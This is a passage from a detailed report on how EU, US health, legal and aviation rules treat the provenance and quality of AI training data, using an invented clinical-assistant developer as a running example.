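The Act is unclear on whether "training data sets" include a foundation model's pretraining text, which is the question that matters most to a developer that buys its foundation model. If pretraining text is included, the invented developer is responsible for 15 trillion tokens that it has never seen; otherwise, its duty covers only the tiny share of text that it chose.

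The literal wording favours the wider reading. The Act defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's learnable parameters, which includes pretraining text, whoever runs the training. Article 10 applies to systems that use trained models and makes no exception for models trained by another company. The narrower reading would also let a developer avoid the data rules by buying a model instead of training one, though a poisoned document could do the same harm in either model.

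The Omnibus gives this reading some further support. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the developer, so that the developer can comply fully with the Act. Legislators added the words "AI model" in 2026 and made breaches punishable by fines. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. These provisions make sense if the developer's own compliance depends on facts about the model's data. But a developer also needs information about the model for other reasons, such as assessing accuracy and security, so the amendment does not settle the point.

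The purpose of Article 10 suggests the narrower reading. It requires data that is relevant to the system's intended purpose, but a model maker gathers web text before anyone has planned a hospital assistant, and most of that text has nothing to do with medicine. The Act also has a separate chapter for model makers, with its own documentation duties. If Article 10 covered pretraining text, model makers would in effect have to meet the high-risk standard as well, through their customers' contracts. Annex IV does mention pretrained systems from other companies, but it requires the developer to explain how it used, integrated or modified them, and does not specifically mention their data.

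When development involves no training of AI models, Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to test data. This provision fits software built from hand-written rules better than a product that only adds instructions and a retrieval library to a purchased model. A company selling such a product might argue that it trains nothing, but the argument is weak because the product still depends on a trained model.

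The third paragraph allows datasets to meet the quality criteria in combination instead of one by one. The invented developer could argue that the pretraining text supplies general knowledge of language, that its own journals and clinical examples supply the medical relevance, and that together they suit a hospital. This argument covers relevance and representativeness fairly well, but not origin, because good specialist data does not show where the web text came from. The developer could report the missing information under point (h), but that point concerns gaps that prevent compliance, so listing the gap without a remedy would come close to admitting a breach.

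The draft classification guidelines do not resolve the matter, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, was also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Legislators could have clarified Article 10 in the Omnibus, but their amendment to its first paragraph only updated the cross-references.

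The Act's wording supports the wider reading somewhat better, but the narrower one is easier to apply. A cautious developer would assume that the origin of pretraining text is covered, ask the model maker about it and keep the reply, even if it is a refusal. The developer would then rely on its own data and tests to establish fitness. If the narrower reading prevails, this approach will have involved little unnecessary work. If the wider one prevails, recorded refusals may not be enough, and the developer may have to choose a model whose maker discloses more.

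### Dates and missing standards

The Article 10 duties do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, a year later than planned.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The invented developer could launch its assistant in 2027 and stay outside Article 10 as long as it left the design alone. But it will want to replace the foundation model within a year or two, which would be hard to call a minor change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

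Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into procedures that a company can follow. If a company shows that it complies with a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that it meets the corresponding requirement, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. The presumption would be especially useful for Article 10, since its phrases "sufficiently representative" and "best extent possible" leave much to judgement.

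The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and the rest were still in development.

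Developers have no finished European standard for their datasets. The relevant draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets in AI, and its companion, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. VDE expects the finished versions to be the first choice for compliance. In the meantime, it points to two international standards, the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle. It also recommends a process that runs from specifying what data the system needs, through collection and preparation, to retiring the data, with a data management report as the main proof. This process is a sensible way to organise the work, but following it does not give a system the legal presumption of conformity.

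### The complaint of double regulation

Medical device companies object that they must now satisfy two laws. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the industry's trade association, argues that the device regulations already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It argues that adding the AI Act creates paperwork without raising the standard, and may delay patients' access to new products. The European Parliament had supported moving the AI requirements into device law, but the Council preferred parallel rules and prevailed.

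The exemption for machinery strengthened the complaint. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that it will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. This figure is an upper limit based on an earlier industry report, and DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that lobbies for technology companies. Still, it is not obvious why a diagnostic tool should have to follow two sets of rules when a factory robot follows only one.

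The legislators reply in recital 37 of the Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the law. They argue that the AI Act complements product law instead of repeating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Companies may build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. The assessment under device law also covers the AI requirements, so a manufacturer should not need two separate procedures. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit individual AI Act duties there, including those in Article 10.

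The legislators have the better case on data, because neither trade association identifies a device rule that already requires a company to document the origin of its training data or examine it for bias. The associations' complaint about overlap is more persuasive for risk management and general documentation, where the overlap is easier to see. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the Act as overregulation and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", since they mostly provide extra time.

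The dispute has since shifted to a separate reform of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023. According to Taylor Wessing, the reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act only a limited role. The proposal was still before legislators in May 2026, when MedTech Europe named it as the next target of its campaign. If they adopt it before August 2028, the invented developer may meet its data duties through device law instead. Delaying the records for that reason would be rash, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the origin of 2 billion tokens two years after collecting them.

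## Preparing data evidence for the FDA and other US health rules

The US has no close counterpart to Article 10. The FDA asks about training data mainly when a company applies to sell a medical device, and its guidance on what to provide is not binding. The developer of a clinical assistant therefore needs to determine whether its product is a medical device.

### Which clinical assistants the FDA regulates

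The FDA regulates software function by function, so one product can combine functions that are devices with functions that are not. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. A function is excluded only if it meets all four of the law's criteria.

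Criterion 1 excludes software that processes medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace. An assistant may read a radiologist's written report but not the scan, and a single blood-glucose result but not the stream from a continuous monitor. Criterion 2 requires the assistant to work from medical information, such as patient records, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Criterion 3 requires it to support, but not direct, a health professional's judgement. Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

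An assistant that advises patients or their carers is a device. So is one that warns hospital staff of sepsis or stroke, because they would have no time to check its reasoning. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

If the hypothetical clinical assistant reads only text, handles no emergencies and shows the guideline behind each suggestion, its developer can reasonably argue that it is not a medical device. The same product would probably be a high-risk system in the EU.

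Data documentation can determine whether the FDA treats software as a device. To satisfy Criterion 4, the agency recommends describing the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents their patients and whether the developer kept its development and validation data separate. In one FDA example, the developer of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still treats the software as a device, partly because doctors cannot see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. In another example, software that ranks depression treatments is a device partly because users cannot get the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

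A developer can therefore sometimes stay outside device regulation by disclosing more. This is fairly easy for a retrieval library, since the assistant can show the title, date and version of each guideline it cites, but it is harder for pretraining text. When software gives a specific diagnosis, the FDA won't apply its relaxed policy if nobody can verify that the information came from "well-understood and accepted sources". The guidance does not discuss foundation models. The hypothetical developer could argue that each recommendation is based on the cited guideline, not on 15 trillion tokens of undisclosed text, but that argument fails whenever the model overrides what it retrieved, as the Brazilian model did before further training.

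### What the draft guidance on AI devices asks for

If the assistant is a device, the developer will usually have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. The fullest description of the data evidence is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which was published on 7 January 2025 and is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, so a developer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

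The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, including its instructions, describe for users the data used to develop the model: its sources, the study sites, the sample size, the demographic mix, and how the developer determined the correct answer for each case (the ground truth). The labelling should also give similar details about the validation data, state the performance criteria that the developer set in advance, and disclose known limitations. For example, when a device suggests a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know if the training data included only a few patients with it.

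The submission itself should give more detail. The FDA regards the model as part of how the device works, so its reviewers examine how the developer managed both the training and test data.

| Subject | What the developer should describe |
|---|---|
| Collection | The clinical sites by name, the dates, and the size and limitations of each dataset; why any existing database is suitable; how it generated any synthetic data, and why that data suits the purpose |
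| Cleaning | How it handled incorrect, duplicate, incomplete and missing data; test data should receive only the processing that matches real use |
| Ground truth | How it established the correct answers and how uncertain they are; if clinicians decided them, how many, with what qualifications, and how much they disagreed |
| Labelling of examples | The annotators' expertise and instructions, how it checked their consistency and settled disagreements, and how it will correct mistakes |
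| Storage | Version control and security for the training and test data |
| Independence of test data | How it divided the data, how it kept the test set away from development, and why the test is a robust external check |
| Representativeness | How the patients, diseases, equipment and sites compare with those the device is intended for |

To keep test data independent, the FDA says it should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Naming every site would help expose the kind of overlap that inflated the scores of COVID-19 imaging models. The developer should also explain how the patients and medical practice behind any foreign validation data compare with those in the US.

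The list deals mainly with origin and fitness, two of the five claims that provenance can cover. Version control partly supports integrity. The list does not cover whether the developer had a licence for the data, or call for proof that the developer used no other data.

The list suits a device trained on patient cases better than one trained on documents. The hypothetical developer's 2 billion tokens of journals and guidelines have no study sites or patient ages to report. The developer could give publishers and dates instead, and describe the clinicians who wrote its 40,000 examples as annotators. The list fits its 3,000 test cases much better, because the developer can say which hospitals supplied them, who decided the correct answers, and how it kept the cases from the engineers.

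The FDA's draft is much clearer than the AI Act about pretraining text. It recommends that developers who use a pre-trained model "specify the dataset that was used for pre-training" and explain how they obtained the model. The invented developer can only describe the dataset by repeating what the model maker has published, which is the size of the corpus. It can show how it obtained the model with a contract or a download record. The FDA also recommends describing models in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent one, which nobody outside the model maker could do here.

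A developer could submit the model maker's refusal to disclose the dataset and ask the FDA to rely on tests of the assistant instead. The draft leaves open whether the agency would accept this. The safest course is to ask the FDA before building the product, through its Q-Submission programme, which gives companies feedback on their plans before they apply.

### Retraining data and change control plans

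Developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, which would make frequent retraining impractical. If developers can specify the changes in advance, they can describe them in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

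The current version of this guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is final, unlike the draft on AI devices. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA explained the data requirements at length in the December 2024 version.

In that version, the developer had to state how it would collect, label, store and control new data for each planned change. It also had to explain how all the data used to train and test the original device related to the data for later versions, and how it would keep the test data separate throughout. The plan should identify what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or evidence that patients have changed. If a retrained model doesn't meet the acceptance criteria set in advance, the developer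 must record the failure and leave the change out. When a change goes ahead, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the data behind it.

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune its assistant every six months on 5,000 new examples. Its plan could state that practising clinicians in named specialties will write the examples, that two other clinicians will check each one, and that the test cases will come from hospitals that contributed none of the examples. In the second year, a contractor supplies 1,000 examples of unknown authorship, and the developer uses them. The update no longer follows the plan, so it probably needs a new submission, even if the assistant's scores improve.

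A developer needs records of where its retraining data came from to show that it followed its own plan. If it lacks them, it may lose the right to make the change without further review.

A plan is less useful for replacing the foundation model. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the developer can verify, such as retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. The developer cannot specify the training data of a model that another company has not yet built. Switching to next year's model would therefore probably require a new submission, and in the EU it would probably end an older product's exemption from Article 10.

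Changes to the retrieval library fall in between. Adding a guideline does not retrain the model, but it can change the advice doctors receive. The invented developer would do well to include library updates in its plan, with rules on which sources qualify and which test cases it will rerun after each update.

### The discussion paper on generative AI devices

Neither guidance was written mainly for assistants that compose their own answers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there are few precedents to follow. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October.

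The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither guidance nor draft guidance. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is not proposing policy or communicating what evidence it will expect. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to adopt the paper's ideas. A developer can use the paper to anticipate the FDA's questions but cannot claim to comply with it.

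The FDA has traditionally relied on extensive software tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Its starting point for generative AI is that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such tests to be practical, according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests assessing risk on a grid. One axis is what the software does, in four steps: non-directive, action directing, action taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. Summarising a hay fever guideline would probably be near the bottom of both scales. Recommending that a doctor stop a patient's blood thinner before surgery directs an action, and a mistake could be fatal.

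A function's position on the grid can also depend on its user. The law firm WSGR notes that the same answer may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, how its regions correspond to the FDA's three existing device classes, or how much evidence each region requires.

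Evaluation before sale would have two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. In the first stage, called benchmarking, the developer would run standard tests of three competencies. WSGR describes these as safety (whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its intended task) and generalizability (whether it performs well across the conditions it will meet in practice). Devices that carry out tasks autonomously would face additional tests.

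The second stage, clinical confirmation, would examine the device in real or realistic use. Lenz lists several possible methods: running the assistant on past patients' records, having clinicians judge its answers, testing it with standardized patients, and using shadow deployment, in which the assistant runs alongside normal care without influencing it. Lenz also lists prospective studies, which follow new patients, but the FDA would not necessarily require one for every device.

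The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" as configured for real use, not the foundation model alone. The hypothetical developer could not rely on the model's excellent scores on medical exams, because the developer's own prompts, retrieval library and safety filters also shape the answers. It would have to test the complete assistant, and probably retest it after the model maker changed the model. According to Covington, the FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help developers detect such changes.

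Under this approach, the most important data evidence would concern the test set. The FDA describes benchmarking as using published, reusable tests, which are the most exposed to contamination. The agency appears aware of this problem, because WSGR reports that it asks whether qualified third parties could keep test datasets sequestered. It also asks how developers should account for differences between synthetic test data and real patients. Until the FDA answers these questions, a developer would be wise to supplement any public benchmark with recent, unreleased cases and record who has had access to them.

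Lenz, an expert in device regulation, finds the proposed methods reasonable but largely familiar, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious criticism is that the paper does not explain how to specify what a generative device should do, although acceptance criteria depend on that specification. This is a real gap, because an assistant that answers any medical question has no target as obvious as the share of fractures that a fracture-detection tool should find.

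The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to carry them out. For now, the discussion paper does not replace the data requests in the 2025 draft. The agency plans to finish that draft and to write separate guidance on generative AI in the same year, so a developer should prepare both its data records and its tests of the finished assistant. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the discussion paper also raises the possibility of a voluntary master file through which model makers could give the FDA confidential information, including training-data provenance.

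Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came later. In the meantime, the agency made policy partly through individual decisions, authorising the first change control plans as early as 2020. The first generative assistants to pass review may set the standard for data evidence in the same way.

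### What cleared devices disclose in public

Public documents have rarely included the data that the FDA recommends describing. The agency usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a device, and several research teams have checked what these summaries contain.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, including the sources and size of their datasets. The average score was 3.3. More than 90% of the summaries did not give the source of the training data, and about three-quarters did not describe the demographic mix. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

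*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar omissions in the documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. 81.6% did not report their ages, so a hospital with many elderly patients could not have used most of the documents to judge whether a device had been tested on people of a similar age.

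These figures measure public disclosure, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen much more in the confidential submissions. Many of the devices predate the current recommendations, and most analyse images, so the results are only a rough guide to what a language-based assistant would disclose. Still, they show that the FDA has authorised devices without the public being told where the training data came from. The 2025 draft could change this, because it recommends putting data sources, sites and demographics in the labelling. It also includes a template for a model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits.

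### Source attributes in health-record software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers AI tools inside electronic health records, whether or not the FDA regards them as devices. The federal health-IT office (ONC), which certifies record software, published the rule in January 2024. Medicare's payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to buy certified products. HTI-1 introduced 31 "source attributes" for predictive decision support, and since 1 January 2025 vendors of certified software have had to make this information available to users for each predictive tool they supply.

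Several attributes require the vendor to describe the criteria for including or excluding training data, how well that data represents different demographic groups, and how relevant it is to the setting where clinicians will use the tool. Others cover external testing, including the source of the test data and who conducted the test. The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include a language model that makes recommendations.

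The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum quality for the data. It applies to the record vendor and not directly to the invented developer. However, a vendor that supplied the assistant as part of its record system would need the developer's answers to complete the list.

ONC has since proposed removing the requirements for source attributes, which it calls model cards. It published the proposal, HTI-5, in December 2025 as part of an effort to reduce the burden of certification, and comments closed in February 2026. Vendors should check whether the change has taken effect before writing the 31 attributes into new contracts. If the requirements are removed, the main federal incentive to describe the training data of an assistant that is not a device would be the FDA's Criterion 4, which a developer has to satisfy to stay outside device regulation.

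## Finding the duties that apply to legal and engineering assistants

Most legal and engineering assistants need no approval before sale. Outside the EU AI Act's high-risk classes, a company can sell a tool that drafts contracts or sizes beams without showing a regulator any data. The main duties fall on the lawyer who signs the court filing or the engineer who seals the drawing. They are responsible for the work whatever software they used, and their professional rules contain little about training data.

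The developer's own duties come mostly from general law. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged, among other things, that none of the company's technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law. DoNotPay paid $193,000, and the final order of February 2025 bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer. So a developer that advertises the quality of its data may have to provide evidence for its claims.

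The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The directive covers injury and damage to private property but not purely financial loss, so it matters more for an engineering assistant whose mistake causes a balcony to collapse than for a legal assistant whose mistake causes a client to lose a lawsuit.

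### What lawyers must check

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory. It interprets model rules that each state adapts, and the authorities in each state discipline lawyers under that state's version.

Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, but does not have to become an AI expert. The lawyer must also check the tool's output, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer with good experience of a tool built for legal work may need to check less than a lawyer using a general chatbot. Both lawyers remain fully responsible for the result.

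The ABA warns that a tool may give unreliable or discriminatory results if its training data is limited, outdated or biased, but this warning does not require lawyers to obtain a list of the data's sources. The ABA is stricter about tools that learn from what users type, because one client's secrets could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

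A law firm is likely to ask a developer whether client documents ever become training data, who can read them, and when the developer deletes them. The developer can answer from its own records, provided its contract with the model maker also rules out training on customers' prompts.

The court rules discussed here govern what lawyers file, and none requires information about what an AI model was trained on. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas has a local rule requiring lawyers who use AI to review and verify its output. Some individual judges require lawyers to disclose AI use. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered its own certification rule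 but decided against it in June 2024.

Proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the training data represents the population involved in the case. The rule would cover an AI system's estimate of a car's speed from video, for example, but not a brief that a lawyer drafted with AI. Developers of engineering assistants that produce analyses for litigation should therefore expect questions about their data, unlike developers of legal research software.

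### Current and traceable sources

A provenance record is most useful to a lawyer when it is attached to each answer and identifies the judgment, the passage and the date someone last confirmed that the judgment was good law. The provenance of pretraining text matters less, because a lawyer cannot cite that text and must open the cited case anyway.

A cited case may not exist, or it may exist but not support the statement, which researchers call misgrounding. It may also be real and accurately quoted but overruled, like the superseded guideline on blood thinners in the invented clinical library. Following a link to the source reveals the first problem immediately, and reading the passage there reveals the second. To find the third, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

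The most thorough independent test of commercial tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Stanford and Yale. In 2024, they tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
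| Lexis+ AI | about 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | about 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal library | about 43% |

The legal tools searched professionally edited collections, so bad sources cannot explain most of these failures. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. In another, the Westlaw tool invented a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules. Ask Practical Law AI kept its error rate down partly by giving incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

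These percentages somewhat overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers included questions with false premises and other known traps. Both companies have also changed their products since 2024. Results were better in a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, which tested three legal research tools, ChatGPT and practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools but scored roughly six points lower on the quality of its sources. The comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis, so it does not update the Stanford figures.

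The most important measure in practice is how many errors remain after the lawyer's review. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students completed six tasks with different kinds of help. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, made about as many hallucination-type errors as those without AI, while students who used a reasoning model with no legal library made more. This is decent evidence for retrieval, although students in an experiment may check more carefully than a lawyer facing a deadline.

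Some lawyers do not check AI-generated citations at all. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from 2025, lawyers used Westlaw's and Google's AI tools to outline a brief. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A court-appointed special master ordered two law firms to pay $31,100. He would have needed the lawyers' records to trace the invented cases to a particular tool, so developers have a reason to log which documents the assistant retrieved for each answer.

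### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Whether a developer may train on legal publishers' text is a separate question, and a US appeals court has now ruled on it. US judgments are public, but publishers add their own text. Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, puts headnotes (short summaries of the points of law) above each judgment.

Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* notes that Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. LegalEase and its subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The "great" answer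 was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Westlaw's editors had in effect supplied some of the labels too.

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, which Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that headnotes are original enough for copyright because editors choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to express them. It also rejected the defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Ross argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to users, but the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and considered the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just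 ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

Critics and supporters disagree about how far the ruling should go. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since editors generally follow a court's language and there are few ways to state a point of law. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders and expects the reasoning to hurt generative AI companies. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

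Ross differs substantially from a generative AI company. Jahner (2026) explains in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's product generated no text, copied fairly uncreative summaries and competed with Westlaw more directly than a general chatbot competes with a novel. The first two differences make Ross's conduct look milder than a generative AI company's, and the third makes it look worse. These differences offer little reassurance to a developer of legal assistants, because if it trains a generative research tool on Westlaw's or a competitor's notes, it will also be selling a substitute to the same law firms.

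The case also shows why a developer needs records from its contractors. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for copying by LegalEase and the subcontractor. The evidence of copying came from comparing texts. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the judgments, and the district judge reviewed them and found copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 (79%). A developer can run the same comparison on its fine-tuning examples before release. If an example is much closer to a publisher's note than to the public judgment, the developer needs to license the note or have the example rewritten by someone who has not seen it.

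Ross is still contesting the ruling. PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026) reported that the company had been given more time to ask the court to reconsider, and Ross then asked all of the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case. They refused on 2 December, and Ross plans to petition the US Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* (2026). Ross normally has 90 days to do so, and the Supreme Court accepts few cases. For now, the ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

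### Engineering standards that have become law

Engineering assistants face a similar problem, because private bodies write and sell most technical standards. Governments adopt some of those standards into building codes. In April 2026 the Third Circuit considered a case about UpCodes, a company whose searchable database of building codes included standards from one such body, ASTM. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court held that UpCodes had probably shown fair use even though it copied the text word for word, because it served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is.

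The ruling came at a preliminary stage, and ASTM may produce better evidence of lost sales at trial. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* warns that the ruling is "not a green light for AI training". The ruling helps a developer that wants to display an adopted standard in a retrieval library. It gives much less support for training on the standard, and none for standards that no government has adopted.

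A developer also has to record which edition of a code each place has adopted. The 2021 International Building Code, a model code that many American cities adopt, refers to the 2016 edition of the structural loading standard ASCE 7, and the 2024 code refers to the 2022 edition. If an assistant cites the 2022 edition for a city that still uses the 2021 code, the document is authentic and current but isn't the one the law requires.

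### Design assistants and AI inside certified products

An assistant that helps an engineer design a bridge is a tool, and the engineer's review is the main safeguard. American engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control and supervision. In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who used AI for a report and for design drawings. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave only a cursory review to the drawings, which had wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board criticized the poor review but not the decision to use AI, and it did not ask what data the software was trained on.

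AI inside an aircraft or a car differs from an engineering assistant because no engineer checks each output before it takes effect. The aircraft or car needs approval, so regulators examine how its maker developed the AI.

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a company to formally qualify a development tool if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A language model that drafts test cases for an engineer to check needs no qualification. If the company drops the check to save time, it needs evidence about the model itself. Other fields could adopt the same test, since a design assistant's data matters most where the professional's review is weakest.

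### How aviation specifies data

Engineers build conventional aircraft software from written requirements, then trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. They can't trace a neural network this way, because training sets its weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Aviation regulators have responded by treating the training data as part of the specification. If examples determine how the system behaves, engineers must specify and check them about as strictly as code.

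The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the method in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. In November 2025, EASA turned the method into detailed draft specifications for AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), aligned with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. The 2025 text is a proposal, so an applicant cannot yet claim compliance with it.

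The method begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine-learning component is meant to work. For a hypothetical camera system that finds the runway during landing, engineers might set a permitted range for each of these: distance from the runway, vertical angle, sideways angle, light, weather and runway surface. They then write data quality requirements. The table lists the requirements in EASA's concept paper and applies them to the camera.

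| Requirement | What the engineers might specify |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | Images from the approach path, taken with the same type of camera |
| Known origin | The flight or simulator that produced each image |
| Labelling | Who marks the runway's corners, and to what precision |
| Format, accuracy and resolution | The smallest usable image, and the error allowed in recorded distance |
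| Traceability | A log of every crop, filter and conversion |
| Protection from corruption | Checks that no file has changed in storage or transfer |
| Completeness | Enough images throughout the domain |
| Representativeness | A mix of conditions similar to real landings |
| Independence | Different airports in the training and test sets |

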